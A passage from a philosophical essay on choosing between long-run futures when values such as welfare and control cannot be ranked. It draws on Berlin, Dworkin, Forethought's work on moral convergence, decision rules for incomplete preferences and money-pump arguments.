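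One possible answer is that civilisations with other goals will die out. Survival matters for almost anything else people value, which is a good reason to reject goals that would destroy a civilisation, but not a reason to choose whatever survives best. Suppose the society in D (4 for welfare, 4 for control) grows 1 per cent a year faster than the society in C (5 for each). If they start at the same size, D's will be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. Competition will have favoured D, although C is better by both standards.

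The inference from where history is heading to what is good is stronger when people's own choices set the direction. If people in many societies have tried several ways of living, understand the alternatives and keep choosing the same one, their agreement is some evidence that it is good for them. Fukuyama's argument is partly of this kind, because he thinks liberal democracy lasts by satisfying a desire that other systems frustrate. The secure, educated citizens Inglehart and Welzel describe might also be learning to value freedom, rather than just reacting to wealth.

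How much this kind of evidence supports an ideal depends on how people came to choose it. Arthur's buyers all end up with P, but their agreement after the lock-in gives no further support to P, since they would choose it even if Q could have been twice as valuable. Conquest and advertising can also produce agreement regardless of the merits. Present-day convergence, as far as there is any, covers too few of the possible ways of living to show that one of them is best. Convergence through moral reflection, without these pressures, would be stronger evidence.

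### Berlin's case against a perfect whole

Isaiah Berlin thought that the search for a single ideal rests on a mistake about values. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he attributed three assumptions to a long tradition in Western thought: every genuine question has one true answer, people can find a reliable way to reach it, and all the true answers fit together. If these assumptions were correct, we could in principle describe the perfect life by combining the answers to every question about how to live.

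Berlin rejected the assumption that the answers fit together. Complete liberty for the strong lets them oppress the weak, so a society that values equality has to restrict it. A judge who shows mercy to a guilty person punishes them less than strict justice demands. Berlin argued that both sides of these conflicts can be genuine values, so people who disagree about them need not be confused or wicked. He concluded that a perfect whole, in which all good things exist together, is "conceptually incoherent" as well as impossible in practice. Like Karl Popper, he feared what people would do to one another in pursuit of it.

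The conflict between mercy and justice supports this stronger conclusion better than the conflict between welfare and control does. Living extremely well doesn't by definition rule out running one's own life, so future technology might make it possible to score 10 for both, and the dilemma between A and B would disappear. But no invention could allow a judge to punish someone exactly as much as they deserve and also less. Berlin argued that even a transformed society would not resolve such conflicts. If its members no longer saw any tension between justice and mercy, they would mean something different by the words, and their harmony would not combine the values that people have now.

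Ronald Dworkin replied that many of these conflicts come from defining values badly. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he distinguished freedom, the ability to do whatever one wants, from liberty, the part of freedom that a government would wrong people by taking away. A law against murder restricts freedom without violating liberty, so nobody has to regret it as a loss of something valuable. Dworkin thought fair taxation could be defended the same way. If we interpret each value in light of the others, liberty and equality may be compatible.

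Dworkin is convincing about murder, since it is odd to think a murderer's lost opportunity matters. He is less convincing about cases where people lose something they had reason to want. Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) against describing a sacrifice of liberty as a gain in it. A person who gives up a career to look after a parent may be doing the right thing, but redefining a good career does not remove the loss.

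The best reply is that values do conflict, but this doesn't rule out a best future. A family may be unable to afford a house that is both the largest and the closest to work, yet one of the houses it can afford may be better for it than all the others. Similarly, there may be no future that fully realises mercy, justice, liberty and equality, but some compromise between them could still be the best. If the correct weight on welfare were 0.6, A would be better than B, no matter how little control A's inhabitants had over their lives.

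To rule out a best future as well, Berlin needs his further claim that some conflicting values have no common measure. Even that may not be enough, since one future could be better than every rival by all the standards. Where the standards favour different futures, the dispute over whether options such as A and B are really unranked arises again. Regan, for example, could agree with Berlin that every possible future involves some loss and still hold that one is best.

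## Would moral reflection lead everyone to the same ideal?

Even if one future is best, people would have to identify it and want it enough to bring it about. If careful reflection would lead nearly everyone to the same answer, we would have less need to choose between A and B today, because we could trust later, better-informed generations to get it right. How likely this is depends partly on how closely people's ideals would have to match.

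### How exact the agreement has to be

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) argue that the match would have to be very close. They set the value of extinction at zero and compare every future with a best feasible one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of the best feasible value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half.

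Part of their case rests on treating value as a product. If ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, multiply together to give the value of a future, and people achieve 90 per cent of what is possible on each, the future has

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent of the best possible value. To get half the value, they would need about 93 per cent on every factor, and to get nine-tenths of it they would need about 99 per cent. A single failure is worse still. In one of Forethought's examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

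Forethought also considers five factors that each fall at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, but the expected product is only 1/32, and the chance that it exceeds one half is less than one in a thousand. These figures depend heavily on the factors being independent. If one underlying cause, such as how wise a society is, set all five factors to the same value, the expected product would be 1/6 and the chance of exceeding one half would be about 13 per cent. Someone who expects reflection to improve people's judgement on every question at once can therefore accept that the factors multiply and still be much less pessimistic.

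Acting on a slightly mistaken ideal need not do much harm either. Suppose people can choose any pair of scores for welfare and control whose squares add up to 100. If the correct weight on welfare is 0.8, with the rest on control, and they act on 0.6 instead, they still get 94 per cent of the best possible score. The loss is large only if slightly different moral views lead people to choose very different futures.

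Forethought thinks small differences between people's ideals often matter a great deal, because a few ways of using resources may be far more valuable than almost all the others. Two people might both care only about pleasant experience and still disagree about which kind of mind has the best experiences. If one kind's experiences are a thousand times better than the rest, a civilisation that fills its planets with another kind loses nearly all the value it could have created. There is little direct evidence for such extremes. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but these are human memories of intensity, and the minds in question don't exist yet.

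### Easygoing and fussy views

Some moral views are easier to satisfy than others. Forethought calls a view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of likely futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if it counts very few. More precisely, a view is fussy if a future it counts as mostly great would be very unlikely (below 1 per cent, say) when people try no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes.

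Most people probably think of themselves as easygoing. They would be delighted with what Forethought calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it, without war and with very little animal suffering. Whether this future is mostly great depends on how value grows with scale and how to weigh bad things against good ones.

| How the view measures value | What a mostly-great future requires | Type of view |
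|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Nearly all reachable resources, put to nearly the best use | Fussy |
| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same | Fussy |
| Up to a limit on humanity's contribution, counting good and bad separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Fussy |
| Up to a limit on humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad from good | A large surplus of good over bad | Easygoing |

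On the first view, a perfect civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The second view gives similar results because humanity can affect only a tiny part of a very large universe, and value still rises almost in proportion to resources over so small a range.

The third view may need little happiness to rate a future highly, but it can then penalise small amounts of misery heavily. Suppose a utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit on value. If the view treats good and bad symmetrically, a dystopia around one star gets at least halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation across 10²² stars with one star's worth of misery can therefore score at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The fourth view avoids this by subtracting the misery before applying the limit. But it implies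 that if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Forethought finds this hard to believe and concludes that most plausible views are fussy.

This conclusion is open to challenge because showing that three of the four views are fussy doesn't show how probable each view is. The first view also has the strange implication that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. People who reject that gamble have a reason to accept some awkwardness in an easygoing view. Forethought also considers only views that rank every pair of prospects. Someone who thinks that A and B are unranked may have no single best future against which to calculate percentages.

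### Why present agreement may not last

If the target is narrow, people are unlikely to hit it by accident. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, asks whether they would hit it by aiming at it. That would take widespread, accurate and motivational convergence ("WAM-convergence"). Most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and be strongly moved to act on it. They would also have to want to do whatever is best, even if that meant switching from what they already do. Someone who helps the poor simply out of concern for them may carry on after learning that something else would do more good.

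If moral reflection reliably led everyone to the same ideal, it would hardly matter who was in charge, since even a dictator would come to want the right future. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he is surprised by how many people hold something like this view, including some who doubt that there are objective moral truths. He and Moorhouse think such widespread convergence is "pretty unlikely".

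Nearly everyone, whatever their outlook, values health, wealth and the freedom to make decisions. Optimists can cite this agreement, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without sharing more basic values. A hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters, wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant. Someone who thinks that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants favours health because illness gets in the way. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want to redesign people for continuous bliss, even if they end up with few desires of any kind, and the other person would see this as a disaster.

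Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide. People today think that values have improved, because they judge the past by the values they now hold. Even if the improvement is real, much of it happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Forethought points out that chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. The process that helped to end one kind of wrong may not help people decide which populations to create.

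People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move far apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought suggests that moral reflection may be at least partly a random walk like this.

A simple model shows what it would take for people's views to stay close. Two people start with the same view, and each round of reflection moves each of them one unit to the left or right at random. After *n* rounds the typical gap between them is √(2*n*), which is about 14 units after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. If each round also begins by moving both people a tenth of the way towards the truth, the typical gap settles at about 3 units, however far apart they started. This steady pull prevents them from drifting apart indefinitely, but the random moves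 keep them from agreeing exactly, which could still be a problem if the target is very narrow.

### With a moral truth and without one

Whether anything pulls people toward the same ideal is closely related to the dispute over moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) even defines realism and antirealism by what they predict will happen when people come to understand the world in new terms and have to reformulate their values. At the "realist" end of the spectrum, even very different values become similar, while at the "antirealist" end, small initial differences lead to very different results. On the usual definitions, whether people would come to agree is a separate question from whether moral realism is true. There could be a moral truth that few people ever accept, and people could agree even if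 there were no moral truth.

Forethought keeps the questions separate and argues that convergence is doubtful either way. If realism is correct, people may come to believe the truth but not act on it, because it may be far from what they want and even seem alien to them. According to internalism about moral belief, anyone who believes an act is wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it, so people might prefer not to learn truths that would make them give up things they love. According to the rival account, externalism, they could learn the truth and remain unmoved.

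Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests more important than a stranger's, and would give the money to someone else. Few people would cancel the present for this reason. Likewise, they might not want to pursue an ideal future just because their wiser selves would recommend it.

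Wealth could narrow the gap, because once people are rich enough, spending more on themselves benefits them very little, and even a weak wish to do good may decide where the rest of their money goes. By Forethought's figures, however, billionaires now give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would produce at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about people who may be millions of times richer than anyone now alive. But even that much wealth would not exhaust some selfish wishes, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

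If there are no objective moral truths, the gap between what is right and what people want may shrink or disappear, but there is less reason to expect different people to want the same thing. Many antirealists say that each person should pursue the outcome they would favour after ideal reflection. People must then decide what counts as ideal. One person may care most about consistency and accept surprising conclusions, while another may refuse to move far from their first intuitions. Antirealists can't call one way of reflecting objectively correct without accepting the kind of objective standard they set out to avoid.

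Forethought calls the choices that a moral view leaves open "free parameters". Two people who become classical utilitarians still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. People with more complicated views must also agree on how to weigh one good against another. If twenty such questions remained, and two people had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all twenty.

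The antirealist half of this argument looks stronger. If there is no moral truth to discover, it is hard to see why everyone would settle so many details the same way. The realist half depends on a guess that the truth would be unwelcome, and people sometimes act on moral conclusions that require great sacrifice.

*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned draft described as very early thoughts, gives a further reason for doubt even if realism is correct. Human preferences depend heavily on which kind of animal happened to develop intelligence. Intelligent bees or lobsters would have started with different preferences, and it would be lucky if humans alone had started close enough to the truth to reach it. The draft also gives the natural reply that reasoning beings may be able to reach moral truth from almost any starting point, as they can with mathematical truth. For instance,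 anyone who has certain experiences may be able to tell that they are good, but people would still have to try them. If some unusual state of matter supports experiences a hundred times better than any others, a civilisation that never looks for them could agree about everything and still miss most of the value.

### The case for expecting convergence

People who expect convergence can point to mistakes that everyone would want to correct. Some disputes, perhaps including many about legalising euthanasia, are caused by disagreement about facts rather than moral standards. If most disagreements are like this, or come from reasoning errors that people recognise once they are pointed out, then moral views are already closer than they look.

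People who disagree about ethics still share some methods, such as looking for inconsistencies, comparing cases and imagining themselves in other people's positions. Someone who changes their mind in this way can often explain the change in terms their earlier self would have accepted, which would be surprising if reflection changed people's views at random. Many people would also rather entrust the future to someone who will think hard about what is right than to someone who merely shares their present opinions. That preference is hard to justify unless they expect careful thought to lead others to conclusions they could endorse.

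However, shared methods may not be enough to produce agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) develops the philosopher J. L. Mackie's contrast between scientific and moral disagreement. Biologists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree on what kind of experiment would settle the question. People who disagree about ethics may all use thought experiments, but they don't agree to the same extent on how much a thought experiment proves.

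Deference could close some of the remaining gap. People who are all well informed and reason equally well each have some reason to treat their own intuition as only one piece of evidence among many. The two groups in the earlier example give welfare weights of 0.8 and 0.3. If the groups are equally large and everyone defers to the average, they all act on 0.55 and choose A. If the second group is three times as large, the average is 0.425 and they choose B. Deference can produce agreement on what to do, but the result depends on who counts as a peer, and the underlying intuitions may be as far apart as before. Deference also makes most sense if there is a moral truth that intuitions are evidence of. A person who thinks that ethics comes down to what one cares about has no obvious reason to average their concerns with a stranger's.

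A bolder thesis is that a sizeable share of all possible minds, including ours, would reach roughly the same ideals. Any beings that evolved in groups would have had to cooperate, keep promises and limit violence, and they might generalise from these habits in similar ways. This would explain convergence without assuming moral realism. But a society devoted to music and another devoted to mathematics could both forbid theft for the same reasons and still want to fill the galaxy with different things. For the thesis to hold, reflection would have to change their final aims as well as the rules they live by, and evidence that people become fairer or more consistent doesn't show that their final aims change too.

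Good arrangements of matter must be a minute fraction of all possible arrangements, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss convergence. *Should we expect moral convergence?* uses a shuffled pack of cards to show that ordinary evidence can overcome tiny initial odds. The pack has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, yet one look at the cards is enough to be confident which has come up. Forethought similarly notes that hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. The rarity of good arrangements matters less than whether enough people are aiming for them and can tell when they miss.

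### One moral endpoint or several

Moral views could also converge on more than one ideal. Each would be a moral endpoint, a view that cannot be improved by its own standards. Someone who prioritizes preventing suffering above all else might end up wanting a universe without life. Someone else might conclude that joy outweighs sorrow and want as much flourishing life as possible. Both could learn every relevant fact, remove every inconsistency from their views and still see no reason to change.

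If reflection has more than one endpoint, people who start with almost the same view may end up far apart. Suppose the endpoints are weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on welfare, and each round of reflection moves a person halfway to the nearer one. After five rounds, people who start at 0.51 and 0.99 are both within 0.01 of 0.8. But a person who starts at 0.49 is by then at about 0.21 and would choose B, while the person who started at 0.51 is at about 0.79 and would choose A. An observer who met only people who started above 0.5 would see their disagreement shrink quickly and might wrongly expect everyone to agree.

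Moral reflection would probably have far fewer endpoints than there are opinions today. Whatever a society values, it will tend to drop a policy that turns out not to have the effects it was adopted for. Some of the remaining differences may be as unimportant as the colours of a flag. If all the endpoints favoured nearly the same future, it would matter little which one people reached. Reflection might also have no endpoint, if people kept cycling through the same views.

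Forethought thinks it is less plausible than many people assume that humans would converge on one ideal while aliens or artificial minds end up elsewhere. Shared human preferences may explain why people agree on broad aims, but they are too vague to settle every detail of a narrow target. If something about the world does settle those details, it will probably influence other kinds of mind too. So it is more likely that almost nobody converges, or that many different kinds of being do. This reasoning depends on the target being narrow. If an easygoing view is correct, the rough agreement that human nature makes possible could be enough.

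### What agreement would prove

If everyone came to share an ideal, they would presumably take this as a sign that they had found the right one. The philosophers Michael Smith and Michael Huemer both make historical arguments of this kind. Smith thinks moral argument has tended to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people have discovered moral truths. Huemer points to the decline of slavery, torture and conquest and the spread of democracy, and doubts that so many changes in the same direction were a coincidence. The mixed survey evidence on whether values are converging already weakens their case, but Hassan accepts the historical claim and disputes what they infer from it.

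Hassan objects that people can come to agree for "arational" reasons, which have nothing to do with whether a view is true. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their estimates of the movement differed widely at first but grew closer once they had to state them in front of a group. Rulers have applied much stronger pressure. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and their descendants grew up with the new norms. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which abandoned polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

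Agreement among societies is stronger evidence that they are right if they reached it independently than if they copied one another. Suppose ten societies each have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the correct answer to a question with two possible answers. If they reflect independently and all give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, assuming that neither answer was more likely to begin with. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. An observer who sees only the final agreement cannot tell which figure to use.

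Huemer could reply that conformity explains why views spread but not why they have so often moved in a liberal direction. Other theories might explain the direction. *Testing Moral Progress* argues that rising wealth explains variation in values better than the slow discovery of moral truth does, and doubts that opinions differ less now than they did thousands of years ago. The book *Moral Teleology* accepts that there has been moral progress but explains it by cultural evolution and rejects a realist account. Hassan adds Friedrich Nietzsche's theory that oppressed people came to value equality because it protected them from the powerful. Hassan's objection doesn't require this theory to be true. He argues that if such explanations are available, realists need historical evidence that argument caused the agreement, and that people changed their minds because the arguments were good. His objection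 doesn't show that realism is false, but it removes a reason for believing it. He limits the objection to ordinary moral opinion and leaves open what agreement among moral philosophers would show.

Selection can produce agreement without persuading anyone. *Should we expect moral convergence?* uses "power convergence" for cases in which civilisations end up with whatever values bring wealth, technology or large populations, whether or not those values are correct. Even patience, which seems admirable, could spread this way. Patient people save more, so their wealth could outgrow everyone else's, just as the society in D outgrew the one in C. Forethought considers this a possible source of hope, because people who care about others impartially have a reason to save, but a patient miser or fanatic would build up wealth just as effectively.

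Few existing moral agreements come from groups that reached them independently and had nothing to gain by conforming. Advanced technology could help people look for such agreement by simulating long periods of reflection from many starting points. But the choice of simulation methods could also let one set of assumptions shape all the results.

### How much to expect from the future

These arguments have raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he thought it was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Forethought reports that he later moved closer to 10 per cent and now puts the figure between 5 and 10 per cent. He and Moorhouse place more hope in a minority who reach the correct view and can trade with everyone else than in universal agreement. Expected values are averages, so a 7 per cent chance of the best feasible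 future, with almost no value otherwise, gives about the same result as the certainty of a future 7 per cent as good.

Forethought uses a rough calculation to answer an argument that someone who expects almost no convergence might make, which is that they should seize as much power as possible because nobody else can be trusted to pursue the right ideal. In the first case, a person has a billionth of all power, in a world on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if they controlled everything. Multiplying their power by a hundred would add about one millionth of the possible value. In the second case, many kinds of being would converge, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation can expect to achieve 10 per cent of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would also add about one millionth, and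 Forethought thinks that a person who devoted their life to the problem could raise it by more.

On these figures, it makes sense even for someone who doubts convergence to act as if it is possible, unless they think it extremely unlikely. But this depends on how much power they could gain. Someone able to multiply their share by a million would add about 1 per cent of the possible value by their own standards, far more than the calculation assigns to the cooperative alternative. The people most able to impose an ideal on everyone else therefore need some other reason not to try.

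## Choosing one of the remaining futures and staying consistent over time

If people cannot count on moral reflection to decide between A (10 for welfare, 2 for control) and B (2 for welfare, 10 for control), they may have to choose in another way. They can apply a further rule, pick a future without a reason, draw lots, or commit to something that one of the futures offers. But a long-run choice lasts only if later people, who had no part in it, do not overturn it. Even if each decision along the way is permissible, together they can leave a society worse off than it needed to be.

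### Adding a second-stage rule

In Levi's method, the decision-maker first keeps the E-admissible options, those that are best at some acceptable weighting, and then applies a secondary criterion to them. Levi's main example is security, which favours the option whose worst result is least bad. We can take a future's worst result to be its lowest combined score at any acceptable weighting. If every weight on welfare from 0 to 1 is acceptable, A and B can each score as low as 2, while C (5, 5) always scores 5.

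The order of the tests affects which future wins. If the decision-maker removes only the dominated future, D (4, 4), and then looks for the best worst score, C wins. If the decision-maker applies E-admissibility first, C is eliminated, and A and B tie with a worst score of 2.

Minimax regret is another possible second-stage rule. A future's regret at a given weighting is the gap between its score and the best score available at that weighting. The rule selects the future whose largest regret is smallest. C's largest regret is 5, compared with 8 for A or B, so C wins again. Applying E-admissibility first leaves A and B tied, as before.

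A narrower range of weights changes these results.

| Future | Lowest score, weights 0 to 1 | Largest regret, weights 0 to 1 | Lowest score, weights 0.3 to 0.8 | Largest regret, weights 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |

With weights from 0.3 to 0.8, security still selects C, but minimax regret now selects A by a small margin. If E-admissibility comes first, both rules select A, but they would both select B if the range were 0.2 to 0.7. A second-stage rule can therefore turn a slight difference that hardly anyone could defend in the acceptable weights into a firm choice between two very different civilisations.

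Another weakness of minimax regret is that its choice can depend on futures that nobody chooses. Suppose every weight is acceptable and someone thinks of a new future that scores 16 for welfare and 0 for control. The largest regret is now 8 for A, 10 for the new future, 11 for C and 14 for B, so the rule selects A instead of C. Yet the new future gives no information about how A compares with C. This is a serious problem for long-run choices because nobody can list every possible future.

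Because E-admissibility depends on which options are available together, so does Levi's two-stage method. In Stewart's urn example, the method chooses the sure $1.50 on security when only one of the $3 bets is available, but when both are, it eliminates the sure sum before comparing security. Similarly, it chooses C on security against A alone or B alone, but rejects C when all three are available. A parliament that compared the futures two at a time could end up with C, while one that considered them together would have to choose between A and B.

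Levi treats security as a harmless way to break ties. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences*, finds such a rule very plausible but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than giving up a complete ranking does. Levi's order seems right if caution is only a tie-breaker, because every acceptable weighting ranks something above C. But some people think that a good society must guarantee a minimum of both welfare and control, which is a claim about what is good and belongs among the standards they apply at the start.

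A generation that chooses C for its security can at least tell its successors that C will score 5 however much they value welfare. That is a decent reason to leave C to people whose values nobody can predict, but not a reason to stop them from changing it. If a later generation settles on a weight of 0.8, A scores 8.4 by its standards, and that generation has no use for protection against other weights.

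### Picking and drawing lots

*Picking and Choosing* (Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes choosing for a reason from picking, as when a shopper takes one of several identical tins of soup. A shopper who insisted on a reason for taking one tin over another could not buy any. Chang accepts that picking between equally good options is rational. But A and B are not equally good, and whoever picks A gives up a great deal of control. Picking may still be the only thing left to do when no reasons remain, but that loss of control makes it harder to be relaxed about.

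If nothing favoured A over B, the fact that somebody once picked A doesn't by itself give later generations a reason to stick to it. What people build around the pick can give them one. A country that chose at random to drive on the left has good reason to stay there, because changing would be expensive and dangerous. That reason lasts only as long as changing remains expensive or dangerous. An irrevocable pick is much harder to justify, because the people who made it couldn't give those it binds a reason for it.

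Drawing lots at least treats the supporters of A and B alike. Any lottery that gives A a chance between 3/8 and 5/8 has a higher expected score than C for both welfare and control. A fair coin gives 6 for each, while a 3/5 chance of A gives 6.8 for welfare and 5.2 for control. None of these lotteries dominates another, so choosing the odds raises the original problem again.

If two equally large groups support A and B, fairness may settle the odds. But if B's supporters are three times as numerous, they may ask for B to have a three-in-four chance. The lottery's expected scores are then 4 for welfare and 8 for control, so it no longer beats C by both standards.

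The expected score of 6 is also an average that neither outcome of the lottery would produce. Someone who faces many similar lotteries can expect good and bad luck to even out, but a civilisation may hold this one only once, and its members will then live with a score of 2 for either welfare or control. People who find both results alarming have some reason to prefer C, or to divide resources between the two ideals where possible.

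A lottery settles the dispute only as long as people treat its result as final. It binds those who agreed to accept the result before knowing it, but later generations made no such agreement. If the coin selected A, a generation that puts a weight of 0.3 on welfare would do better by tossing again, because a new toss has an expected score of 6 and A scores only 4.4. If that generation may toss again, so may the next, and on average half of the new tosses will overturn the existing arrangement.

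### Whether commitment can create a reason

Chang thinks people can do better than pick. In *Hard Choices*, she distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, from will-based reasons, which come from the person's own commitment. Will-based reasons can settle a choice when the given reasons are on a par. For example, someone who commits to the financial security of a legal career may then have most reason to become a lawyer, while another person in the same position may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher.

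Chang argues that given reasons limit what commitment can do, so people cannot justify just anything by wanting it enough. A society could commit to A or to B, but it could not make D the right choice while C was available. The proposal also depends on the futures really being on a par. If Regan is right that there is a ranking nobody has detected, a society that commits to A may have chosen the worse future.

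Chang says that people sometimes "drift" into an option rather than commit to it, because it is the easiest or the safest, or because it will please their parents. She considers this rational too, since it goes against none of the given reasons. Civilisations are probably more prone to drift than individuals, because nobody makes the whole decision. A society could arrive at A through thousands of separate decisions to make life more comfortable, without anyone committing to give up control.

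It is also unclear how a society could commit in Chang's sense, since she describes an individual who puts their very self behind something. In a society, some people would put themselves behind welfare and others behind control, and each group would have a reason that the other lacked. A popular movement might give most people the same commitment, but they would still need a fair way to deal with everyone else.

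Chang's account gives a generation little basis for binding its successors, because a commitment does not bind even the person who makes it. A promise requires someone else to accept it, but a person can commit alone and can withdraw "even in the next moment". Someone who commits to a partner, marries and later divorces may owe alimony, but this obligation comes from the promise of marriage, not from the commitment. Likewise, a generation committed to self-government may sign treaties that its successors ought to honour, but its commitment gives them no reason of their own to value self-government unless they commit to it too.

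### How permissible choices add up to a loss

Andersson and Herlitz observe that when the usual criteria leave options unranked, there is room for other criteria, such as how well an option fits with one's previous choices. Fit might matter when we make a series of choices among unranked futures.

A society can make the same two moves as the person who gave up A+ (11, 2) for B on Monday and B for A on Tuesday. If the futures are unranked, each move is permissible, but together they lower welfare by one point without increasing control.

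This can happen without anyone tricking the society, because institutions that it dismantles and later tries to restore may well end up slightly worse. The losses can accumulate. Suppose each return from B lowers welfare by another point, every weight is acceptable, and only two futures are available at a time. After eight rounds and sixteen permissible choices, the society could be at (3, 2), which is worse by both standards than D, the future everyone rejected at the outset. Restricting the weights to between 0.3 and 0.8 helps only a little, because the society can still fall to (4, 2).

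### The money-pump argument

Some philosophers conclude that rational preferences are complete, meaning that they leave no pair of options unranked. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues for this using money pumps, which are series of trades through which somebody pays for what they could have kept for free.

The sequence of moves from A+ to B to A is a weak money pump, because nothing forces the society to go past B. If it stopped there, a swindler who had hoped to profit would only have exchanged one future for another. Gustafsson therefore begins by asking which of the two moves was the mistake, assuming the society knew in advance what choices it would face.

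1. Moving from A+ to B and then to A is irrational, because the society gives up a point of welfare that it could have kept.
2. If its preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice.
3. Moving from B to A was not irrational. A+ was no longer available, so its loss was a sunk cost, and the society did not prefer B to A.
4. Leaving A+ must therefore have been irrational. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what people actually do later, so leaving A+ would have been irrational even if the society had stayed in B.

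This supports the precaution of never giving up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something unranked. A society that takes this precaution will stay in A+. Gustafsson then constructs a series of offers in which the precaution works against the society. In the version below, the society starts in A+ and keeps it if it declines all four offers. Accepting any offer ends the series.

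| Stage | Offer | If the society declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10, 2) | It goes to stage 2 |
| 2 | A worse version of A (9, 2) | It goes to stage 3 |
| 3 | B (2, 10) | It goes to stage 4 |
| 4 | A worse version of B (2, 9) | It keeps A+ (11, 2) |

The society reasons backwards from the last stage. At stage 4 it might take either option, because (2, 9) and A+ are unranked. Declining B at stage 3 could therefore lead to (2, 9), which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. Following the precaution, the society would accept B. At stage 2 it is therefore choosing between (9, 2) and B, which are unranked, so it might take either. Declining A at stage 1 could then lead to (9, 2), which is worse than A, and could not lead to anything better than A. The society therefore accepts A, although it could have kept A+ by declining at all four stages.

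Nobody is likely to face exactly these offers. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because whether people are rational should not depend on which situations they happen to face. He also doesn't require that people have compared every pair of options, only that they would rank any two if they did compare them.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not select a future. A society that fills the gap by adopting a weight of 0.6 on welfare would keep A+, while one that adopts a weight of 0.4 would choose B. Either weight protects the society from the series of offers. The argument is a reason to settle on some ranking and keep to it, but it provides no evidence about which of A and B is better.

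### Refusing anything worse than what one gave up

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that people can keep the gaps in their preferences and still avoid the loss by never choosing an option they think is worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley is discussing whether advanced artificial agents would have to behave as if they maximised expected utility, but the reply applies to any decision-maker.

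A society that follows this rule may leave A+ for B, but it will not then move to A. In the four-stage series, if the society has declined A, it won't accept (9, 2) at stage 2. If it has declined B, it won't accept a worse version of B at stage 4, so it keeps A+. Declining the first offer can therefore lead only to A+ or B, so the society no longer has any reason to accept A out of caution.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes people act against their preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and people can foresee both their options and their own later choices. Suppose they turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. Choosing Z would go against their preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Y and Z would both be worse than X, and they would have foreseen this and kept X.

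In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves related results for a rule about whole plans. At each point, people may follow any plan that is still acceptable, unless another such plan strictly dominated it earlier. This rule prevents foreseeable losses whether people reconsider their plans at every step or reason backwards from the end. The proofs also cover many cases where chance affects the outcome.

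Gustafsson argues that past options should not matter. Once A+ is no longer available, a society in B has the same options as one that never had A+, so it is hard to see why moving to A should be irrational for one and not the other. He also thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about keeping to a plan, or about not having lost out, once the better option is out of reach.

This is a good objection to the claim that rationality *requires* people to follow Thornley's rule. It is less effective against people who simply adopt the rule. They do not prefer A to B, so staying in B is no worse by their own standards, and they avoid a loss they can foresee. Thornley needs to show only that sensible agents could act this way, whereas Gustafsson needs to show that gaps in their preferences would be irrational even if they acted this way.

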